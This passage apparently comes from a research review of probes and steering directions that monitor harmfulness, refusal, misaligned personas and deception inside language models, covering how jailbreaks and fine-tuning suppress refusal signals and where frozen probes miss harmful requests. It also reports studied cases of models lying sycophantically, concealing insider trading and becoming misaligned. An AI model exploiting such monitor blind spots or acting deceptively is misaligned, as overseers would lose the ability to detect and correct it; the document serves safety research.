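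Here are Chua and colleagues' results at layer 27, with those of Chowdhury and colleagues for comparison:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness at the request | Refusal before the answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | high | low | Chua and colleagues |
| Role-play wrapper | mostly kept | mostly lost | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Rewording of the request | below zero | high | Chua and colleagues |
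| Disguise as computer code | low | low | Chua and colleagues |

The jailbreaks in the first two rows work by blocking refusal, while those in the last row work because the model fails to recognize the harm. A monitor based on the harmfulness direction should therefore work much better against personas than against code.

The reworded requests fit neither explanation. The model answered them even though its refusal reading was high before the answer began. This contradicts the claim in Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The most likely explanation is that something in the rewording raised the reading without making the model more likely to refuse.

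The effect of rewording may also vary by model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested two models on harmful instructions paraphrased to look harmless. The paraphrases succeeded 70% of the time on both, but the SAE features for harm behaved differently in each. Zhao and colleagues' result for persuasion, another form of rewriting, also suggests that rewording a request doesn't always hide the harm.

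Chua and colleagues then fitted new directions on the first 32 tokens of the model's answers, contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones and refusals with harmful answers. For persona framing and rewording, the harmfulness reading during the answer was as high as for ordinary harmful prompts, even though for rewording it had been negative before the answer. For disguised code, it rose only moderately.

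They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. A simpler possibility is that the answer contains plainly harmful text, which the model would register no matter who wrote it. Either way, monitoring the answer can catch some jailbreaks that monitoring only the prompt would miss. The size of the effect is less certain, because the comparison used, for each kind of attack, the token with the strongest reading.

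The refusal reading also rose during these answers, but the models didn't stop. Chua and colleagues say the signal came too late to change the answer. That explanation can't apply to the reworded requests, because their refusal reading was already high before the first word of the answer.

The paper's training method, HARC, also tests the two explanations. It trains the model so that harmful inputs activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. This should help if the model registers harm but fails to act on it, but not if it registers no harm to link to refusal. On Llama, average success across four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, while success for disguised code fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Both results are as expected, although HARC also trains the model on examples of refusals, which would help somewhat on its own.

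### More than one refusal direction

Refusal may not depend on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ such that every combination

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \quad \lambda_i \geq 0 \text{ and not all zero},$$

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone, and the search found cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones.

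In ordinary models, having several directions doesn't provide protection when a jailbreak suppresses one of them. When Coalson and Hong removed only the difference-of-means direction from four models, harmful requests succeeded far more often.

They then trained models to have real backup refusal directions. In each round, they found a refusal direction, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%.

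Jailbreaks still lowered the readings in this model, but unevenly. The first five of the ten directions were clearly active on harmful requests. A suffix attack lowered all five readings by 10–15%. Two other attacks lowered the first two by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. No attack made all five directions inactive. Across five models trained in this way, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average.

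In an ordinary model, a sharp fall along the refusal direction usually means that the model is about to comply. In one of Coalson and Hong's models, the first direction can lose half its strength while the model still refuses, so a monitor that relies on this direction could wrongly predict compliance. The last five directions were nearly inactive on every kind of prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the model learned to refuse partly by nonlinear means, which no projection would detect.

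### A low reading or a changed meaning

A jailbreak can lower a direction's reading without making the direction inaccurate. If the refusal reading falls and the model then complies, the reading was correct. But a low refusal reading doesn't show that the request is harmless.

A low harmfulness reading is harder to judge. For disguised code, it may accurately reflect what the model registers, even though it is wrong about whether the request is harmful. Developers usually want a monitor to detect whether a request is harmful, but a direction can show at most whether the model registers it as harmful.

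One way to test whether the meaning has changed is to restore the old signal and see whether it still has its old effect. Chowdhury and colleagues' repair experiment comes close to this. In the late layers of Gemma, the difference between harmful and harmless states at the start of the answer shrank to about a quarter of its original length. Together with the value of 0.11 along the old direction, this implies that the added vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original difference. The old direction could therefore still cause refusal inside the wrapper, and the main change was in how strongly the model activated it.

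The same figures also show some change in the representation. The remaining difference at the start of the answer pointed about 63° away from the original, compared with about 32° at the request. A direction refitted inside the wrapper would therefore differ considerably from the original. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that adding even neutral instructions to harmful requests makes models refuse less often, and finds evidence in Qwen3 1.7B that these instructions also shift the geometry of refusal.

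Chua and colleagues' reworded requests are a better candidate for a case where the refusal reading has lost its meaning, because the reading was high but the model complied. Steering along the same direction on those prompts would show whether it still caused refusal there.

Unfamiliar wording can also lower a harmfulness reading without any jailbreak. The probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* detected 97% of harmful prompts phrased like its training data but only 49% of unsafe prompts phrased differently. Training the probe on more varied sources helped it catch more of them, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sounded harmful from 12% to 64%. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories. A test on jailbreaks should therefore include plain requests on the same topics and harmless requests in the same jailbreak format.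 Without them, one can't tell whether the jailbreak, the topic or the phrasing caused a low reading. A probe that passes these tests may still fail on inputs optimised to fool it.

### When the user seems trustworthy

Whether a model refuses may also depend on how it represents the user. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 13B, using harmful requests reworded to make the harm less obvious. They built steering vectors for user traits, such as curious, altruistic or selfish, and applied them at layer 13. Subtracting the "selfish" vector, which should make the model represent the user as less selfish, raised the response rate from 39% without steering to 52%.

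Simply describing the user had a different effect. Most descriptions of an antisocial user made the model answer less often, but "curious" was the only favourable description that made it answer significantly more often. Ghandeharioun and colleagues speculate that the model treats self-praise as a sign that a user is untrustworthy.

They also found that steering the model's impression of the user worked better than steering refusal directly. Their best refusal vector raised the response rate by only 7.7%, compared with about 35% for the "selfish" vector. But they built the refusal vector from answers to multiple-choice questions about whether to respond. Arditi and colleagues point to earlier work in which a vector of this type controlled refusal in multiple-choice tests but not in longer answers. Arditi and colleagues fitted their own direction on requests, and it did control refusal in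 free-form answers, including on Llama 2 13B. The difference in response rates may therefore reflect how the first refusal vector was built more than the relative importance of refusal and the model's impression of the user.

To see why the user mattered, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the model's internal states into a new prompt and had the model explain them. Under some user personas, it interpreted dangerous requests more charitably. These interpretations don't necessarily mean the model missed harm. A pharmacist and someone with a grudge could ask which medicines are dangerous together for very different reasons. If harmfulness depends partly on who is asking, a harmfulness direction should respond to that too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the stricter view that a model's decision to answer dangerous requests shouldn't depend on the user's attributes.

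Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the 2026 experiments on role-play and on HARC don't settle whether newer models behave the same way, because they varied the character the model plays or the form of the request, not the user. A direct test would keep the request fixed, change only the description of the user, and take both the harmfulness and refusal readings. If only the refusal reading changed, the model would be making an exception for that user while still representing the request as equally harmful. A change in the harmfulness reading as well would mean that the description had altered how the model represents the request itself.

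## Reusing a direction after the model has been fine-tuned

Unlike a jailbreak, which changes only the prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the same prompt can produce different internal states. A direction fitted on the old model may therefore not work on the new one. Refitting it after every update takes time and labelled prompts, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its model would rather use one probe for all the resulting versions.

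### How training can change a reading

If fine-tuning changes the state that a prompt produces from $x$ to $x + \Delta(x)$, the score of a frozen linear probe with weights $w$ changes by

$$w^\top \Delta(x).$$

Only movement along $w$ affects the score. In this invented example, each state has two numbers, the probe reads the first one, and the alarm threshold is 2:

| What training changes | Average harmful state | Average harmless state | Effect on the frozen probe |
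|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | Works |
| All states move sideways | (4, 5) | (0, 5) | Works as before |
| All states move back along the direction | (1, 0) | (−3, 0) | Same ranking, but most harmful requests fall below the threshold |
| The direction rotates by 60° | (2, 3.5) | (0, 0) | The gap halves, and about half of harmful requests fall below the threshold |
| Only later layers change | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | Works, but the model may stop refusing |

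A new threshold corrects for the backward shift. After the rotation, refitting the probe would recover the full gap of 4. When only the later layers change, the probe still detects harmfulness correctly and needs no adjustment, but its output no longer predicts what the model will do.

Real training can also move some prompts further than others, which makes the effects harder to tell apart.

### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

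Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a chat model's refusals. We can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or still does but refuses less often.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, ranging from 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used three datasets of general instructions and answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of maths word problems (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions (MedQA). Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Including repeats and 18 runs that trained all the weights, they produced 138 fine-tuned models.

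In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which Cao and colleagues count as weakened refusal. Most of the weakening came from the general instruction data. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. The single-task datasets mostly did not weaken refusal, but GSM8K raised harmful compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points.

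When asked how to rob a bank, for example, Llama 3.1 8B refuses. It still refuses after 200 training steps on GSM8K, but after 200 steps on Alpaca it starts listing instructions, the first of which is to research the bank's security. Cao and colleagues scored the request in all three models with the original model's frozen probe, on a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1. At the template's last token, the score was 1.02 in the original model, 0.52 after Alpaca and 1.01 after GSM8K. At the request's last token, the probe still classified the request as harmful in both fine-tuned models.

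The same pattern held across the 138 models. At the request's last token, AUROC never fell below 0.9987 and retention of the original separation ranged from 0.97 to 1.13, even when including a version of Ministral 8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.87 in models whose refusal held but 0.38 in models whose refusal weakened. The median miss rate of 39% reported earlier for the weakened models was also measured at this position. At the request's last token, the old threshold missed at most 3% of harmful requests.

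In the weakened models, the states at the request's last token moved by a median of about half the distance between the original harmful and harmless averages, and in one model by 1.5 times that distance. But the old threshold still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly, so the movement must have been mostly perpendicular to the direction.

At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless requests stayed where they were. In the weakened models, the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores shrank to a median of 53% of its original size. The spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.3 because some harmful requests moved much further than others. No harmless request crossed the old threshold in any model, so checking only for false alarms would not have revealed that the monitor was missing two in five harmful requests.

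### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning changes the states at the template's last token in general, as the control probe for request length showed earlier. The question is how much of the drop is specific to harmfulness. Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and other requests. These are the median retentions:

| Probe or test | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal held | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal held |
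|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unfamiliar sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

At the template's last token, the harmfulness probe had higher retention than the length probe where refusal held (0.87 against 0.72) and lower retention where refusal weakened (0.38 against 0.58). In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower harmfulness retention than every version whose refusal held. Length retention separated the two groups without overlap in only two models.

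Retention also fell gradually as harmful compliance rose. Across all 138 models, retention at the template's last token had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful compliance. Among versions of the same model, the correlation ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. However, the same level of retention can correspond to different changes in compliance in different models. Versions of Qwen3 32B with weakened refusal retained 0.57–0.76, while some versions of Gemma 3 12B retained only 0.42–0.50 even though their compliance had risen by at most 8 points. Retention can therefore be used to rank versions of one model, but not to estimate how often a given version will comply.

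Scores shifted most for the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered. At the template's last token, these requests had a median score of 0.39 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.62 for the harmful requests it still refused. The original model's scores were poor predictors of which requests would be answered after fine-tuning, so these weren't mainly requests that had been borderline before it.

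No single cutoff separates answers from refusals, though. After Alpaca training, Llama gave instructions for robbing a bank at a score of 0.52 but refused a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home at a score of 0.30.

### Why "decodable" does not mean "used"

The old probe can still detect harmfulness at the request's last token, which shows that the fine-tuned models retain this information but not that they use it when they answer. For comparison, a probe at the template's last token in the original models can tell long requests from short ones with an AUROC of 0.89–0.94, but this doesn't show that the models refuse requests because of their length.

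Base models, which have never learned to refuse, provide stronger evidence. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained new harmfulness probes on three base models and on the chat models built from them. Depending on the layer, AUROC was 0.907–0.944 in the base models and 0.946–0.976 in the chat models. Most of the information such a probe uses therefore comes from the initial training. If fine-tuning undoes only what safety training added, the probe should lose little accuracy.

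We don't yet know whether the change at the template's last token causes the weaker refusals. The timing suggests that it might. In the 22 runs that Cao and colleagues tracked to weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. But a model may also keep refusing until its state has moved far enough, in which case a gradual change in the state would affect behaviour late. A better test would be to restore the old state at that token and check whether refusal returns, similar to the test Chowdhury and colleagues ran on role-play jailbreaks.

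### When the training data is harmful

To weaken refusals, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with answers. In 12 of the runs, which used 25 to 100 examples each, the average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 1%.

Probes fitted on the original models at the final token of the prompt were applied unchanged to the damaged ones. With 100 training examples, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 combinations of model, layer and random seed. The old threshold did much worse. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and the threshold's accuracy was 0.60 or less in 49 of the 72 cases. Its accuracy tended to be lower the further the scores had moved.

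The ranking looks less robust here than in Cao and colleagues' models, where AUROC at the template's last token stayed at or above 0.981. Part of the difference is that Lee and colleagues used a harder test, with harmful and harmless prompts from the same dataset. Even on the undamaged Llama, their probes reached only 0.958–0.973. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored about 0.84, and the frozen probes, which read the model's internal states, beat it in 67 of the 72 cases.

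Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the threshold using only harmless prompts. They kept the probe's weights and set the threshold so that the probe would flag 5% of a sample of harmless prompts. This partly repaired the probe on damaged versions of Llama, raising average accuracy on new prompts from 0.602 to 0.713, with both classes weighted equally. But it made some cases worse. On a version of Llama fine-tuned on harmless data, accuracy fell at all four layers, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Harmless prompts can be used to correct the false-alarm rate, but not to find out how the probe now scores harmful prompts.

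The position in the prompt where a direction is read may also matter after a model has been trained to comply with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that this training barely changed the harmfulness reading at the end of the request.

### Larger changes to a model

*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on long outputs from a stronger one, is a much heavier intervention than a few hundred training steps. The distilled models that Tsatsos tested had learned from 800,000 samples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Frozen probes still worked on these models, even though the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 31° to 35°.

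A rotation of that size is normal. Distillation rotated 38 control directions by similar amounts, though Tsatsos had built them from properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The angle also didn't predict the change in AUROC. The rotation measures how much the model has changed overall, so it is a poor reason to discard a probe.

The alarm rates changed more than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones. In Cao and colleagues' models, however, the old threshold missed harmful requests and raised no false alarms. So without a test, we can't predict whether an old threshold will flag too many prompts or too few.

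A threshold can also fail when the model hasn't changed. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, and it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another. Someone who tests a fine-tuned model on new prompts could easily blame the training for an error that the prompts caused. Running the same prompts through the original model avoids this mistake.

### The same SAE before and after training

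A frozen SAE is useful for finding out what training has changed because it can follow many features at once, while a frozen probe follows one concept that researchers chose in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a frozen SAE to study emergent misalignment in the company's model GPT-4o.

Researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They ranked the features by how much their average strength rose on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

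The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the training datasets compared. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the measured misalignment rate was still 0%.

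Reusing the SAE this way assumes that its feature names still apply. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) correctly argues that, because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its output reflects a real change in the model. But a feature may become stronger either because the model is expressing the old concept more or because training has given the direction a new use. In the second case, the feature's name would be wrong, because it was based on text that the model processed before fine-tuning.

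Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar because their fine-tuning was brief. They note that longer training might require other tools, such as *crosscoders*, which learn a shared dictionary of features for two models. Subtracting the toxic persona feature still worked in the fine-tuned models, which is their best evidence that the feature kept its meaning.

A low reconstruction error is weaker evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a fixed SAE to track a model through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Of the features active before or after training, 71.6% were active both times. The share of variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%, so someone checking only the reconstruction error would have missed most of this change. Because the SAE failed to capture about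 half the variance even before training, it could also have missed other changes. The features drifted most in the late layers.

### Misaligned personas in open models

Fine-tuning on medical advice will strengthen medical features whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same domain. The comparison covered four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using medical, legal and security advice.

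Only 7–27% of SAE features changed, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the change. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant's identity. This broadly matches the results on GPT-4o.

Vetter and colleagues then selected about 30 features per model by their descriptions and steered with them. About a fifth of them made an aligned model misaligned. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from the same group of strongly shifted features almost never had this effect.

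The size of a feature's shift after training did not predict how well it steered, so a large shift is a reason to examine a feature but not evidence that it drives the new behaviour. A feature's effect on an aligned model also did not reliably predict its effect on a misaligned one. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that had induced the most misalignment did not realign the fine-tuned models across domains. Steering tests on the original model therefore can't replace tests on the fine-tuned one.

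### Persona vectors from early in pretraining

*Pretraining*, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, changes the model far more than any fine-tuning does. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether trait vectors survive pretraining. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining.

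A base model doesn't follow instructions to be evil, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait and asked, for example, what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A judge model kept only coherent texts that showed the trait. The researchers then computed trait vectors in the usual way from these texts and others about a character with the opposite trait.

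Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model still increased the traits, although later vectors worked better. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity near zero, so 0.3 is a real resemblance, but most people would want a much higher value before treating two vectors as interchangeable.

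Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the persona and later training only strengthens or weakens it. Most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy came when developers trained the model on preferences between answers. But some of the paper's results suggest that the persona's content changes too. Although the labels stayed the same during pretraining, the texts behind the evil vector came to include more sadism, and those behind the sycophancy vector came to include less of the indirect sycophancy that avoids addressing a problem.

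Transfer also depends on the model. In Apertus 8B, evil vectors extracted before pretraining reached 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model, while early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly kept working. All of these tests used steering, so we don't know whether an early vector can also detect its trait in a finished model.

### Which position to read, and when to reset or refit

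The request's last token is the safer place to read the direction when detecting harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. The template's last token is better for checking whether an update has weakened refusal. This check compares readings along the same frozen direction across versions of the model. It takes one pass through the model per request and doesn't require generating or judging answers.

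Probes at the request's last token can miss harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, a weakness unrelated to fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues' original probes flagged only 27–51% of such requests there, compared with 97–99% at the template's last token. But at the template's last token, the probes also flagged 47–83% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 1–6% at the request's last token. Training a probe at the request therefore requires varied data, while setting the threshold for one at the template requires many harmless examples that sound harmful.

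The threshold needs checking after every update, on both harmful and harmless prompts and at the position the monitor uses. If AUROC is still high but misses or false alarms have risen, a new threshold is enough. Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts can help after damaging training but hurt after benign training, so it shouldn't be automatic.

Refitting is worthwhile when the frozen probe ranks examples worse than it did before fine-tuning, or when a probe trained on the new model separates the classes much better. In Tsatsos's eight comparisons, refitting would have raised AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.033. Refitting is easier to justify after training that changes the model's character or causes emergent misalignment, because both kinds of training rotated truth directions substantially in Sturgeon and colleagues' Llama model.

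Refitting the probe at the template's last token hides part of the drop that reveals the weakened refusal. A developer who refits there should also keep the old probe and continue recording its scores.

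## Making a direction hold in more contexts

Changing a monitor's threshold or refitting its probe fixes the monitor for one context, but a deployed model is used in many. Refitting also needs new labels each time, and it may not be enough. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) moved hallucination probes between datasets and refitted them with 500 labelled examples from each new dataset. This brought the average AUROC above 0.70, which is still far from reliable.

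Researchers have therefore tried to build probes that need fewer repairs. Some train their probes on more kinds of data, some train a separate probe for each kind of problem, and some describe the model's states in coordinates that change less between contexts.

Choosing a better layer takes almost no extra work. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes for a model's uncertainty and found that most layers did about equally well on data like the training data. When the data differed more, early and final layers became much worse, while middle layers held up best. Testing only on familiar data would not have revealed this difference.

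### Training on more kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested how well truth probes carry over from one kind of truth to another, and whether training on several kinds helps. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- *Definitional*, such as how many sides a triangle has.
- *Empirical*, such as the temperature at which water boils.
- *Logical*, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C.
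- *Fictional*, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- *Ethical*, which judge whether an everyday action was wrong.

They added two kinds of lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked Llama 3.3 70B a science or maths question, then asked it again after a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The honest examples had the same biography and question, but the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model switched only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident.

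For *expectation-inverted lying*, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, then added a true or false statement. They counted the true statements as the lies because the user expects falsehoods.

A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the data did about as well on each kind of truth and lying as the best probe trained on a single kind. The model's states therefore contained a direction that worked for all of them, but training a probe on one kind of truth didn't produce it.

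The jointly trained probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind of lie in the test, so the test doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues recommend using the most varied data possible but warn that probes may still miss new types of deception.

Adding data from more contexts helps only if all of it labels the same concept. In the expectation-inverted data, a probe that followed the facts would score near 0 and one that followed the user's expectations would score near 1, so a score of 0.55 means that the probes did neither consistently. Von Klinski and colleagues' forced-opposite examples use the reverse convention and label the false answer as deceptive even when an instruction demands it. Pooling the two datasets would mean training on contradictory labels.

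Some tasks may also differ too much for one direction to work on all of them. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a direction for correct answers to science questions raised accuracy on world history by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points, but lowered it when the task was to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, needed its own direction.

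The model also limits how widely a direction can hold. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated versions of them. The probes did better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5) on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. If a weak model has no common direction for a fact and its negation, a probe can't find one even with better training data.

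### Why some probes transfer

The covariance-weighted cosine, which predicted transfer between Ying and colleagues' datasets so well, has a simple interpretation. Let $w_A$ be a probe from dataset A, $w_B$ a probe from dataset B, and $x$ a state from B, where both will be tested. Then

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \mathrm{corr}\big(w_A^\top x,\; w_B^\top x\big).$$

It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If B's own probe is nearly perfect, a probe from elsewhere will do well to the extent that its scores agree with those of B's probe. The $R^2$ of 0.98 is therefore less surprising.

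The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, even though probes transferred much better between some pairs than others. For example, the probe for definitional truth reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, while the probe for sycophantic lying reached only 0.60 on definitional truth. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variation in AUROC, while the plain cosine explained as little as 1%. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), found the same close relationship between the weighted cosine and AUROC in eight further combinations of model, layer and concept.

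The weighted cosine can't replace a test in the new context, because fitting $w_B$ requires labelled examples from that context, and anyone who has those can compute the old probe's AUROC directly. It is more useful for explaining a failure. A low value means that the two probes respond to different things in the new data. If the value is high but the monitor still performs poorly, that suggests a problem with the threshold.

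Ying and colleagues also found that some of the failure on sycophancy comes from chat training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The same difference appeared in two Qwen models only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly. This difference may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the experiment didn't test whether the change in geometry causes the behaviour.

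### General directions for reading, narrow ones for steering

To separate general directions from narrow ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the states, and repeated this several times. The first direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained new probes on one kind of truth at a time, and these were accurate on their own kind but close to chance on most others. Further analysis suggested that most directions lie between these extremes, each shared by three to six kinds of truth.

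They then steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured its odds of preferring the right answer to a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Narrow directions raised the log odds by an average of 0.05 (about 5% in odds), and the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about 7%). On questions where the model had been most confident in the right answer, the log odds rose by 0.10 and fell by 0.11, respectively.

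The comparison somewhat favours the narrow directions, because most of them came from factual data and the test was also factual. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and a direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect the model's behaviour. For now, a direction that works well for monitoring across contexts needs separate evidence before anyone uses it for steering.

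### One general probe or several specialised ones

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for giving up on a single deception detector in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with the honest-or-deceptive instructions from *Representation Engineering*, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes couldn't learn whether the statement was true. They varied the instructions across 16 pairs, each describing one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure.

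They tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| General honest-or-deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers picked each best probe by its test results. They ran a fairer test on 16 synthetic datasets, each built around one known type of deception. The matching probe beat the general one on 12 of them but was among the top three of all the probes on only 8. The 16 types of deception don't correspond to 16 separate directions, since several probes often did well on the same dataset, and the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were highly correlated.

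One example suggests that specialised probes can avoid some false positives. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions favour protecting the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about a software fault. The model answers truthfully, but the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. The general probe may have been tracking whether the answer suited the role. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same problem in most earlier probes, which did not separate deception from compliance.

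Natarajan and colleagues analyzed 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. But their statements were all simple facts, and a factor's share of the variation depends on how widely researchers vary it. The forced-opposite examples show that less similar training data can make a large difference.

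These results are compatible with those from Ying and colleagues' joint probe, because that probe had labelled examples from every test domain and Natarajan and colleagues' probes had none. When Natarajan and colleagues trained on each dataset directly, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So a better instruction recovers part of the performance a probe could reach, and training on examples from the target dataset recovers much more.

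Running several specialised probes together also produces more false alarms. If each probe flags 1% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, five probes together flag 4.9% and 16 flag 15%. Correlated probes add fewer false alarms but also less coverage. A company with one well-defined worry, such as a model that hides its abilities, has a good reason to use a specialised probe. Catching any lie would require either many probes or joint training on varied examples, and neither covers deception that nobody anticipated.

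### Fewer and better dimensions

A probe with thousands of weights can use many cues that exist only in its training data. Mahadik and Skapars gave their probe only three numbers. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions about what to disclose while playing eight deceptive roles (such as a spin doctor) and seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower). They averaged the model's states for each role and found the main directions along which the roles differed. They did the same for sycophancy, using flatterers and critics.

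They then projected the states from ten datasets onto the top three directions and trained ordinary probes on the results. When the training and test data came from different datasets, this improved AUROC for most pairs, especially where the original probes had transferred badly. It lowered AUROC for some pairs that had already worked well, and for some probes tested on the dataset they were trained on. These losses are expected, because reducing each state to three numbers removes useful information along with misleading cues. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic roles also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours.

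The evidence comes from only two small Llama models and small test sets. The five sycophancy test sets had 22 to 40 examples each. With 40 examples, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the pattern across many pairs is more reliable than any single gain.

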